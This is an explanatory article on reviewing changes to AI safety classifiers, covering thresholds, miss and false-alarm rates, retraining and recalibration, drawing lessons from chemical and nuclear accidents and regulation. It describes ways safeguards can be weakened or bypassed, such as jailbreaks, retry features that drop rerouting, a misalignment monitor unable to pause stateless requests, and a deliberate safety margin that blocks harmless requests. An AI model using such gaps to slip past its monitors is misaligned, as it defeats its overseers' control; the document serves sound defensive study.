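# Management of change for safety classifiers: approving and re-testing retrained models and new thresholds

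## What is a safety classifier and what can be changed in it?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores requests to an AI system, or the system's outputs, for danger. When the score is high enough, the system blocks the exchange, reroutes it to a weaker model or flags it for review. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their large language models to keep people from getting help with things such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Their staff can retrain a classifier, re-tune it or change the software around it at any time, and often do so within weeks of a product's release.

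### One request, step by step

When a user asks Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models, for help with a virology experiment, safety classifiers check the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers run on every request and also cover anything else the model reads, such as attached files and web search results. Each classifier turns its input into a number, the score, which software compares with a fixed value, the threshold. If the score is below the threshold, Opus 5.5 answers as usual. If it is at or above the threshold, the outcome depends on the classifier. For the biology classifier, the system reroutes the request to the less capable Opus 5 and notifies the user, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. For a classifier that detects attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning,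 the system blocks the request.

Conversations can be flagged for review after the response has been sent. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which software adds a short instruction after each response and Claude returns an assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human reviewers. This kind of flag does not stop misuse as it happens, but it can reveal misuse that other methods have missed.

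The scoring step is often less simple than "one model, one number". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two stages. The first is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's own internal activations while it writes. The probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges the final score mixes the two:

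$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic explains that many false alarms are acceptable in the low-compute first stage, because a flagged exchange only moves on to a closer look. The design has two thresholds, one for escalating and one for refusing, plus a mixing weight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which fast classifiers pick out content about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether to block the response.

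### The two errors and the operating point

A classifier makes two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of truly harmful items that it lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items on which it acts. With scores $s_i$, labels $y_i$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{miss rate}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: y_i=1,\ s_i<\tau\}}{\#\{i: y_i=1\}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: y_i=0,\ s_i\ge\tau\}}{\#\{i: y_i=0\}}$$

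Raising the threshold never raises the false-alarm rate or lowers the miss rate. The operating point is the pair of rates that a given model and threshold produce.

Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, their method catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones at a 1% false-alarm rate. The miss rate is therefore 22% overall and 6% for high-priority conversations. But "harmful" here means that a stronger classifier flagged the conversation. Harmful conversations that both methods overlook aren't counted, and conversations that the stronger classifier flags wrongly can count as misses, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower than 22%.

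Published percentages also have different denominators. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system would have refused 0.05% of all queries in a month of real traffic, which includes both correct and mistaken refusals. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-alarm rate is at most roughly 0.05%, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful queries the system would have missed.

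Error rates can also be miscalculated. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a re-examination of 21 classifiers built to guard AI agents, found that the public code had estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds instead of counting decisions. For one classifier, the reported false-alarm rate was 50%, but direct counting gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, an older machine-learning paper, describes a standard rule for picking a threshold, which is to fix the highest tolerable false-alarm rate and then choose the classifier that catches the most under that limit. Cunningham and colleagues do something similar in most of their comparisons. They set each threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measure how many attacks get through.

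The weak point of this method is that a rate measured on one body of traffic may not hold on another, so an operating point means little unless the traffic used to measure it is also specified. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tuned to 0.1% on WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The gap can be far larger on specialised material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier generation of the same defence, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions of one general exam and 26.05% on a set of harder ones. Small gaps can matter too. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% instead of the intended 1%, which raises the number of legitimate emails sent to analysts from 500 a day to 750.

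### The safety margin

Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw). The other two categories are low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use, such as debugging. The safety margin includes a large fraction of low-risk dual use and some benign use.

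The margin allows for scoring errors, since a harmful request that scores somewhat lower than it should may still be blocked. It also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompting tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Many unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour is likely to be something harmless that the company was blocking out of caution. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's view was that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then had been of this minor sort. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the mechanism is plausible.

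A wide safety margin inconveniences ordinary users because the classifier also flags harmless requests. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model and said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That week, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

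A margin also makes the false-alarm rate harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on "out-of-scope" content, and the company's written rules determine the scope. If those rules cover virology, blocking a vaccine researcher's innocent question is correct under the rules but a false alarm under the definition given earlier. Rewriting the rules can therefore change the reported rate even if the classifier treats every request as before.

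Narrowing the margin reduces complaints immediately, but any lost protection may go unnoticed until somebody finds a jailbreak that the wider margin would have stopped.

### Why a classifier counts as a barrier

Safety engineers use the word barrier for anything put in place to stop a hazard from becoming harm or to limit the harm, such as a relief valve on a pressure vessel. When the barrier is a safety classifier, the hazard is a model with dangerous abilities, and the harm is what someone could do with those abilities.

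Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with its classifiers on. It restricted Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them.

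A classifier is rarely the only barrier. Companies also train the main model to refuse, restrict who gets access and look for patterns of misuse afterwards, which is called defence in depth. OpenAI trains its model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. However, layering makes it harder to judge any single layer. When the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Those figures count the model's own refusals together with outright blocks, so a classifier could get noticeably worse while the combined result barely changed.

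In industries that depend on physical barriers, staff must follow a formal procedure called management of change (MOC) to alter a barrier. The organisation describes, assesses, authorises and checks each modification before it takes effect. A replacement that meets the original design specification, called a replacement in kind, is exempt.

### What can change

For a safety classifier, the candidates for such a procedure fall into eight types:

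- The threshold: aiming for refusals on 0.2% of WildChat instead of 0.1% would lower the threshold and touch nothing else.
- The weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside the model: Cunningham and colleagues built one classifier on Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained a later one from Haiku 4.5.
- The training data: for their probe, the same team replaced yes-or-no labels with graded scores from a larger classifier.
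- The policy text, or "constitution", which defines what the classifier should catch: in August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the one for Fable 5's biology classifier to carve out benign uses.
- The action taken when the classifier fires: Anthropic at first rerouted Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 4.8, and later to the more capable Opus 5.
- The products and users covered: Anthropic gives some vetted security organisations access to Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions.
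- The guarded model: OpenAI carried its activation classifiers, which read a model's internal signals, over from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.
- The surrounding software: a developer adds a "retry" button whose requests omit the setting that turns on rerouting.

One release often combines several of these changes. The August update to the biology classifier started with a change to the policy text, followed by new training data written to match it and then new weights.

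Changes to the traffic a classifier covers, the model it guards or the surrounding software can alter protection even when the classifier's file stays the same. A classifier gives no protection on traffic that never reaches it. For example, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even thorough testing of the classifier itself would not have revealed this gap.

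Changing the guarded model matters most when the classifier reads that model's internal activations. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, and old classifier weights could produce nearly meaningless scores on a new model. A classifier that reads only text is less affected. Cunningham and colleagues compared two text classifiers that guarded different Claude models and judged that the difference in models hardly affected the result, because earlier work had found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier's own. That argument covers how often attacks succeed, but not how much an attacker gains from each success, which is greater with a more capable model. Anthropic seems to take this into account, since it kept Opus 5's biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 but gave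 the more capable Opus 5.5 classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

Some software changes matter much more than others. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that every call to the model must carry the rerouting setting, and that retry buttons and similar features can silently drop it. The effect is fairly mild: the user gets an annoying refusal instead of an answer from a weaker model, but the block stays intact. A more serious example involves OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by the AI that go beyond what the user intended. The monitor can normally pause or end a conversation when it detects a severe problem. But some requests reach Astra through an interface that keeps no link between one request and the next. The monitor still checks these requests and can send an alert, but it cannot automatically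 pause the conversation.

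## How does process safety control changes to a barrier?

Management of change spread through the chemical industry after accidents in which staff altered a working plant without noticing how the alteration affected its protection. One of the best known happened on 1 June 1974 at a chemical works in Flixborough, near Scunthorpe, England.

### Flixborough

Nypro's works made caprolactam, the raw material for a type of nylon. In one section, hot cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, flowed through six reactors in a row. The working pressure was about 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is roughly one bar), and safety valves were set to open at 11 kg/cm² to release excess pressure.

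On 27 March, staff found cyclohexane leaking from a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove the reactor, join the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe and restart, according to the official Court of Inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975). Only one person at the meeting was seriously concerned about restarting without knowing why the reactor had cracked, and nobody saw the bypass as more than routine plumbing. The works engineer had left early that year, and no mechanical engineer on site had both the qualifications and the authority to insist on proper checks.

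The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the pressure. But the two openings were at different heights, so the pipe had bends in it, and it sat between two bellows, flexible joints that absorb expansion. At working pressure the liquid pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes and tended to twist the assembly. Nobody calculated whether the pipe or the bellows could stand this, or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which contained a clear warning against such an arrangement without proper support. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Workers finished the bypass by the evening of 29 March.

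The bypass held for almost two months. On 1 June, during a start-up, the pressure and temperature rose higher than before and it ruptured. The escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaging more than 1,800 houses. The Court spent much of its time on a rival theory that a smaller pipe had burst first, but rejected it because it required a long chain of unlikely events.

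The Chemical Engineer (2024) reports that calculations for the inquiry showed the bellows were likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the pressure at which the safety valves opened. On the original plant, operators could safely let the pressure drift upwards during start-up, as at least one technician regularly did, because the valves would open before anything broke. With the bypass in place, the pipe would break first, so the safety valves no longer protected the plant even though nobody had changed them. The usual leak test after a major shutdown went up to only 9 kg/cm², so it would not have revealed this weakness.

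The Court recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that a competent person inspect and test the system after any significant modification and before the system goes back into use.

Two other changes preceded the bypass, and neither looked like an engineering project. Mundy (2024), in *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*, notes that staff had sprayed cooling water on the reactor to deal with an earlier small leak. An additive in the water contained nitrates, which caused the steel to crack. Mundy, a process safety engineer at bp, isn't certain that a review would have caught this, because it might have needed both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how steel corrodes. The second change was the works engineer's departure. Mundy argues that companies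 should review changes in personnel too, though many still don't consistently.

### The American rule, step by step

In the United States, the main rule on changes to chemical plants is 29 CFR 1910.119(l), part of the federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, enforces it. The rule applies to processes that involve more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of flammable gas. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and changes to facilities that affect such a process.

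A non-binding appendix clarifies what counts as a change. It mentions computer program revisions and changes to alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically stop a process when conditions are unsafe). According to the appendix, operators can adjust pressure, temperature or flow within the limits in the operating procedures, but going outside those limits requires a review.

The only exemption is for a replacement in kind, one that "satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn pump seal for one of the same material, size and rating would qualify. But if the specification omits a property that matters for safety, a part that differs in that property can be installed without review. Whether a retrained classifier could ever count as a replacement in kind depends on how retraining changes its errors, which the next section examines.

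For everything else, the procedures must make sure that staff address five matters before the change:

- The technical basis for the change. For the Flixborough bypass, this would have meant calculations for the bent pipe.
- Its impact on safety and health, including effects on equipment that nobody is altering, such as the safety valves.
- Any modifications to operating procedures.
- The time period for the change, which matters most when it is meant to be temporary.
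- The authorisation requirements.

The last item lets the employer decide who must approve a change, and the paragraph does not bar the person who proposed the change from approving it. The appendix suggests scaling the review to the change. A checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a formal hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

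The employer must inform and train everyone whose work the change affects, including contractors, before the affected part of the process starts up. The employer must also update any of the plant's safety information or operating procedures that the change makes out of date. The safety information includes the design basis of relief systems, safe limits for temperature and pressure, and details of interlocks and detection systems.

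A change significant enough to alter that information also triggers a pre-startup safety review, a final check before dangerous chemicals enter the modified equipment. The reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design specification, adequate procedures are in place, training is complete and the change has been through management of change. Because the management of change review has already considered whether the change is a good idea, this review checks whether workers built what was approved.

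These requirements were still in place on 13 August 2026. OSHA has a wider revision of the rule on its agenda, but the law firm Orr & Reno (2026) reports that the July 2026 agenda lists it as a long-term action, meaning OSHA expects no new action on it within 12 months. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule for the same kinds of plant, and its 2026 proposal in the Federal Register would realign that rule with OSHA's.

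### Changing an automatic safety system

OSHA's rule is broad and covers both equipment and paperwork. The closest physical equivalent to a safety classifier is one kind of equipment, the safety instrumented system. It has a sensor that measures something, such as the pressure in a vessel, a logic unit that compares the reading with a fixed value called the trip setpoint, and a device that acts, such as a valve that cuts off the feed. A classifier's score corresponds to the sensor reading, its threshold to the setpoint, and its block to the closing of the valve.

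Engineers rate these systems by their average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the system does nothing when it's needed. This is close to a classifier's miss rate. A system at safety integrity level 2, the second of four levels, must have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. For a simple system with one channel, the probability is approximately

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

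where $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test and $T$ is the time between full tests. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per year and staff test the system every year, the result is 0.005, which is within level 2. If they start testing every three years to save money, it rises to 0.015 and the system drops to level 1. Nobody has altered any hardware or software, so a review that covered only physical modifications would miss the change.

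IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, has its own procedure for modifications. Staff first carry out an impact analysis to work out how the proposed change could affect safety. If it could, they return to the earliest development stage that the change affects and redo the work from there. Replacing a sensor with a different model may mean returning to the detailed design, while a change in what the system has to protect against means returning to the hazard analysis. Staff need proper authorisation before they start the modification. Afterwards, they verify that the modified system meets its specification and validate that it does its job once installed.

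The standard also requires records of tests showing that the change works as intended and of tests showing that it has not harmed the parts nobody meant to modify. The second kind is easy to skip because people naturally test what they have been working on. It matters most for software, where one edit can affect distant parts of the system.

### Alarm setpoints

An alarm is a weaker barrier than an automatic trip because it works only if a person responds in time. Two closely related standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, cover alarm management. Both require a team to justify each alarm by recording what it warns of, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. The team derives the setpoint from that reasoning, and later changes to the setpoint must go through management of change.

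Suppose that the level in a tank rises by 1% a minute and an operator needs eight minutes to stop the flow. An alarm at 90% leaves ten minutes before the tank overflows. If someone raises the setpoint to 95% because of false alarms, there will be fewer of them, but the operator will have only five minutes. The alarm will still sound whenever the level reaches 95%, so a test of the alarm alone would find nothing wrong.

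Operators are allowed to silence a nuisance alarm temporarily, which the standards call shelving. The control system limits how long the alarm can stay shelved and keeps it on a visible list. Periodically comparing the live settings with the approved ones helps catch unauthorized changes.

### Temporary bypasses and emergency changes

Staff sometimes have to switch off a barrier, for example to repair or test a sensor while the plant keeps running. IEC 61511 allows this only if the site limits how long the bypass can last and uses compensating measures, which temporarily make up for the lost protection. If the automatic trip on a tank is out of service, the site might fill the tank more slowly and station an operator beside it with the authority to stop the pump.

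Time limits matter because people get used to temporary arrangements. According to the appendix to OSHA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody monitors them. The appendix recommends repeating the management of change procedure when the period ends to make sure that everything has returned to its original condition. Mundy suggests that managers regularly check how many temporary changes are in place and how many are past their due date.

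A full review may take too long in an emergency, and plants often run through nights and weekends without a full engineering team on site. Mundy describes some companies that allow emergency changes under a streamlined process and assess them fully at the first opportunity. This requires someone competent to judge the change to be available whenever the plant is running, and the streamlined process must keep the core parts of the normal one. OSHA's paragraph on management of change contains no exception for emergencies, so an American plant would still have to address the five matters before making the change, even if only briefly.

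### Which changes need the regulator's permission

Under OSHA's rule, a chemical company approves its own changes, but nuclear power plants in the United States have less freedom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor based on a safety analysis report, and a significant change can require a licence amendment. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments*), determines which changes need one.

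A plant can make a change alone only if it passes two tests. The change must not require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and conditions in the licence itself. It must also avoid all eight of the following results:

- more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report already covers
- more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
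- more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- the possibility of a new type of accident
- the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceeding or altering a design limit for a barrier that holds back radioactive material
- a departure from the method of evaluation that the safety report used.

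The plant's own staff apply these criteria, so the NRC depends on their judgement. For each change made without an amendment, staff must write an evaluation explaining why it didn't need one. The plant also sends the NRC a summary of these changes at least every 24 months and keeps records of changes to the facility until the licence ends. OSHA's rule doesn't require such a summary.

The eighth criterion stops a plant from changing its equipment and its calculation method together. If a new method gives a better result than the old one, an analyst can't tell whether the plant is safer or the method is more lenient. In 1997 the NRC's staff concluded that a valid comparison must use the same accepted method to analyse the plant before and after a change. A team that replaces a classifier and its test set at the same time has the same problem.

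The current rule does not define "more than minimal" with a number. A 2026 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would loosen the rule by letting plants use calculated changes in risk, such as changes in the yearly frequency of reactor core damage, to show that they meet the first two criteria. Plants would still have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth.

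The other proposed change concerns the eighth criterion. Plants could revise their methods without asking the NRC each time if it had already approved their programme for checking such methods and the new method met that programme's criteria. The NRC would then review how a plant establishes that a model is credible, rather than every model. The agency argues that computer models now improve too quickly for individual reviews, and cites FDA guidance as a precedent. The proposal resembles the FDA's advance authorisation of changes to medical AI. However, the NRC would require a tailored programme for each method, and rejected a single generic one because methods and reactor designs vary too much.

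### How nuclear plants handle setpoints

The setpoints of a reactor's protection system get special treatment. Engineers start from the analytical limit, the value at which the safety analysis assumes that protective action begins. They then subtract an allowance for errors in the instruments. For a quantity that is dangerous when high, such as pressure:

$$\text{trip setpoint} \le \text{analytical limit} - \text{instrument uncertainty}$$

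With an analytical limit of 2,400 pounds per square inch and an uncertainty of 25, the setpoint could be no higher than 2,375.

Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, requires the technical specifications to include limits on these settings. Raising a setpoint beyond the specified value therefore requires a licence amendment, even if the increase is small and the plant's analysis is convincing. If the specifications leave room for adjustment, the plant can move the setpoint within that range after checking the change against the eight criteria. Even a change in the cautious direction can cause harm, since a setpoint that is too low causes unnecessary shutdowns, which disturb the plant.

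This arrangement lets the regulator control the outer limit and leaves day-to-day adjustments to the operator. It depends on having an analytical limit. Physics and engineering tests can establish the pressure at which a vessel is in danger, but a classifier's score has no such natural limit.

### Williams Geismar: a review that missed the hazard

A change can go through every formal step and still leave a barrier useless. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes in detail how this happened at a Louisiana chemical plant in *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016).

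The plant used two heat exchangers, called reboilers, to heat a distillation column. In the original 1967 design, both ran at once and had an open path to a pressure relief valve on top of the column. In 2001 the owner, Williams, installed new valves so that one reboiler could run while workers cleaned the other. This avoided shutdowns, but closing the new valves cut the idle reboiler off from the relief valve. As at Flixborough, the relief valve itself worked as before.

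Williams reviewed the change in the wrong order. The plant shut down for the work from 4 January to 20 February, and staff completed the pre-startup safety review on 1 February. They didn't begin the management of change review until 2 March, when the plant was already running with the new valves, and managers approved it on 6 April. The pre-startup review therefore couldn't confirm that the change had been through management of change, which is one of its purposes.

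Six departments answered a checklist with "yes", "no" or "n/a". Their answers focused on the new valves themselves, such as how to document and inspect them, and overlooked how the valves affected the rest of the process. The reviewers indicated that nobody needed to lock the valves open. They judged the existing procedures adequate, although the only relevant one was a generic procedure from 1996 that assumed the opposite arrangement of hot and cold fluids. They also decided against a process hazard analysis, a structured study in which a team works through what could go wrong. Staff left several questions on the pre-startup form blank, including whether the relief valves were lined up, and managers approved the form anyway.

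Williams had several later chances to fix the problem:

- A hazard analysis in 2001 considered what would happen if someone closed the valves at the wrong time, but predicted only a minor disturbance.
- A second analysis in 2006 did find the danger. The team recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Staff locked only the valve on the reboiler in use, and in January 2010 they marked the task as complete. They carried out no management of change review for this modification, probably because key personnel didn't realise that it needed one.
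- In 2008 an outside engineer checking the plant's relief valves emailed Williams about the same hazard. The company relied on its existing plan to lock the valves.
- The 2011 analysis listed locked valves on both reboilers as a safeguard. The team had taken this from the tracking records, and nobody went to look at the valves.

On 13 June 2013, an operations supervisor was investigating a drop in hot water flow. He probably opened the water valves on the idle reboiler, which contained liquid propane and had no path to the relief valve. The reboiler exploded about three minutes later. The supervisor and another worker died, and 167 people reported injuries. The plant stayed closed for 18 months, and OSHA issued $36,000 in fines.

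The CSB recommended improvements to the plant's safety management, including assessments at least every three years, led by an expert independent of the site. The agency recorded that Williams had acted acceptably on one of the recommendations (CSB, 2017).

### How often do reviews fail, and are they just paperwork?

Figures on how often change reviews fail are scarce. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Out of Control*, examined 34 incidents involving control systems and attributed about a fifth of them mainly to changes made after the system had entered service. That shows changes are a common source of accidents, but it doesn't give a failure rate for reviews. Calculating one would require counting all the changes plants made, including those nobody reviewed, and OSHA's rule doesn't require companies to report either number. Skipped reviews don't seem to have been rare at the Geismar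 plant, where the CSB found that Williams sometimes began work on a change before completing and approving the review, against both its own policy and the law.

Critics often complain that management of change turns into form-filling, and the Geismar records support this. The CSB concluded that Williams had used the 2001 review to satisfy a regulation after the fact, and warned companies against treating such reviews as a "check-the-box exercise". The regulations may contribute to this. As the CSB points out, they require companies to consider a change's impact on safety, but don't specify that the review's purpose is to find and control new hazards.

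Mundy warns that reviews that are too slow can delay safety improvements and tempt staff to bypass the review process. A site that adds questions to the form after every accident could therefore end up with fewer changes going through review.

The usual reply is that companies should keep requiring reviews but improve how they carry them out. Mundy recommends matching the approver's seniority to the remaining risk, using software that blocks the next stage until a qualified person has signed, and having the risks assessed by people sufficiently independent of the proposer. Regular audits can then check how well the reviews were done, as well as whether they took place.

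The evidence from Geismar mostly supports this reply. The pre-startup form included the right question about the relief valves, and answering it honestly would have required an investigation. The 2006 team focused on whether equipment had enough protection from overpressure, and it found the hazard that the checklist reviewers had missed. But even a good review was not enough, because staff carried out its recommendation on only one of the two reboilers. The mistake survived for years because later reviewers trusted the record. An inspection of the idle reboiler's valves would have exposed it.

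## What does retraining or moving a threshold do to a classifier's errors?

Nobody can inspect a retrained classifier the way someone could have inspected the valves at Geismar, because its weights are millions or billions of numbers with no readable meaning. Staff have to compare the errors of the old and new versions to find out what an update did. The changes they should expect depend on whether they moved the threshold or retrained the model.

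### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores. If a company raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, it stops blocking requests that score between the two values and treats all others as before. This reduces false alarms by letting through the harmless requests in that range, but it also misses the harmful ones. Plotting the miss rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the model's trade-off curve, and a new threshold only moves the operating point along that curve.

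This makes the effect on past traffic easy to predict. A company that has stored last month's scores can count the requests between 0.5 and 0.6 without running the model again. To estimate how many of them were harmful, it only needs people to label a sample from that band.

The prediction is less reliable for future traffic, since attackers may exploit a looser threshold once they notice it. Stored scores can also be incomplete. In the two-stage system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second classifier scores only what the probe passes on. Lowering the probe's threshold would send the second classifier exchanges it has never scored, so the stored scores can't be used to predict its decisions on them.

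### Retraining at the same threshold

Retraining gives every request a new score and replaces the whole trade-off curve. A threshold left at 0.5 then picks out a different set of requests.

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the old model misses 5% of the harmful requests (50 a day) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (about 100,000 a day). At the same threshold, the retrained model misses 9% of the harmful requests (90 a day) and wrongly flags 0.3% of the harmless ones (about 30,000 a day).

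Total errors fall by 70% while misses rise by 80%. Accuracy, the share of requests the classifier gets right, improves from 99.0% to 99.7%. Users would notice the improvement immediately, but the people who received harmful answers have no reason to report them.

Researchers often use a different summary, the F1 score, which leaves out the harmless requests that the classifier correctly allows:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

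Here $TP$ is the number of harmful requests caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. On the service's daily traffic, the update triples F1 from 0.019 to 0.057. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the same update would lower F1 from 0.969 to 0.951. Each model's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the mix of requests differs. A team therefore needs to look at the two error rates separately to see how the update changed the classifier.

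### Choosing the threshold again

The company can restore the old miss rate by choosing a new threshold. It runs the new model on harmful examples held out of the training data and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them fall below. If those examples resemble real harmful traffic, misses return to about 50 a day.

The lower threshold also brings back some false alarms. How many depends on the shape of the new curve, which two error rates alone don't determine. For a rough answer, assume that after some rescaling the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Let $z(p)$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The quantity

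$$d = z(\text{miss rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

then stays the same wherever the threshold is, and measures how well the model separates the two groups. For the old model, $d = 1.645 + 2.326 = 3.971$. For the new one, $d = 1.341 + 2.748 = 4.089$, which is only slightly better. At a miss rate of 5%, the new model has $z(\text{false-alarm rate}) = 4.089 - 1.645 = 2.444$, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 0.73%.

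| Model and threshold | Misses a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Old model at 0.5 | 50 | 100,000 |
| New model at 0.5 | 90 | 30,000 |
| New model, threshold lowered to miss 5% | 50 | about 73,000 |
| Old model, threshold raised to miss 9% | 90 | about 43,000 |

The last row shows that the company could have cut false alarms to about 43,000 without retraining, by raising the old model's threshold. Most of the apparent improvement came from accepting more misses, and the rest came from the better model. Retraining could also have lowered $d$ below 3.971, and restoring the miss rate would then have produced more false alarms than the company started with.

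The held-out examples can also be misleading, because companies find many of their harmful examples through the current classifier's flags. A set built this way contains few of the requests that the current classifier missed, so it is a poor test of whether the new one catches them. A threshold that misses 5% of the harmful examples in such a set could miss a higher percentage in real traffic. The set also needs enough harmful examples to estimate a small percentage.

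### Why the same score means something new

Scores can shift even if the new model is no better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. One cause is the mix of training data. Suppose that a model's scores are accurate probabilities for data in which a share $\pi$ of examples is harmful, and that staff retrain it on data with a share $\pi'$. If nothing else changes, the old score $s$ and the new score $s'$ are related by

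$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the share of harmful training examples drops from a half to a tenth, a request that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.1. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 has the same effect as raising the old model's threshold to 0.9. But both models rank all requests in the same order, so lowering the new model's threshold to 0.1 would restore the old behaviour exactly, a fix engineers call recalibration.

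Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, runs a service that scores edits for vandalism. Its *new models coming to ores notes august 19th 2016* (2016) warned developers that one edit's probability of being damaging would change from 0.286 to 0.180 after what was essentially a retraining of the same model. A tool set to alert at 0.25 would have stopped flagging that edit. Wikimedia's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* describes a sensible solution, in which a tool requests from the service whatever threshold currently catches, say, 90% of damaging edits. This works as long as the service's test data resemble the edits the tool handles.

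### Negative flips

Recalibration can't help when the new model ranks requests in a different order. The two versions may then have the same miss rate but miss different requests. An item that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. In the invented example, the old model caught at least 40, and possibly all, of the 90 requests that the new model misses. After the company lowers the threshold, both versions miss 50, and the number of newly missed requests could be anywhere from 0 to 50. Staff can't work out that number from the miss rates, so they have to run both versions on the same items.

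The term comes from work on image recognition. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{\#\{i:\ \text{old model right on } i,\ \text{new model wrong on } i\}}{N}$$

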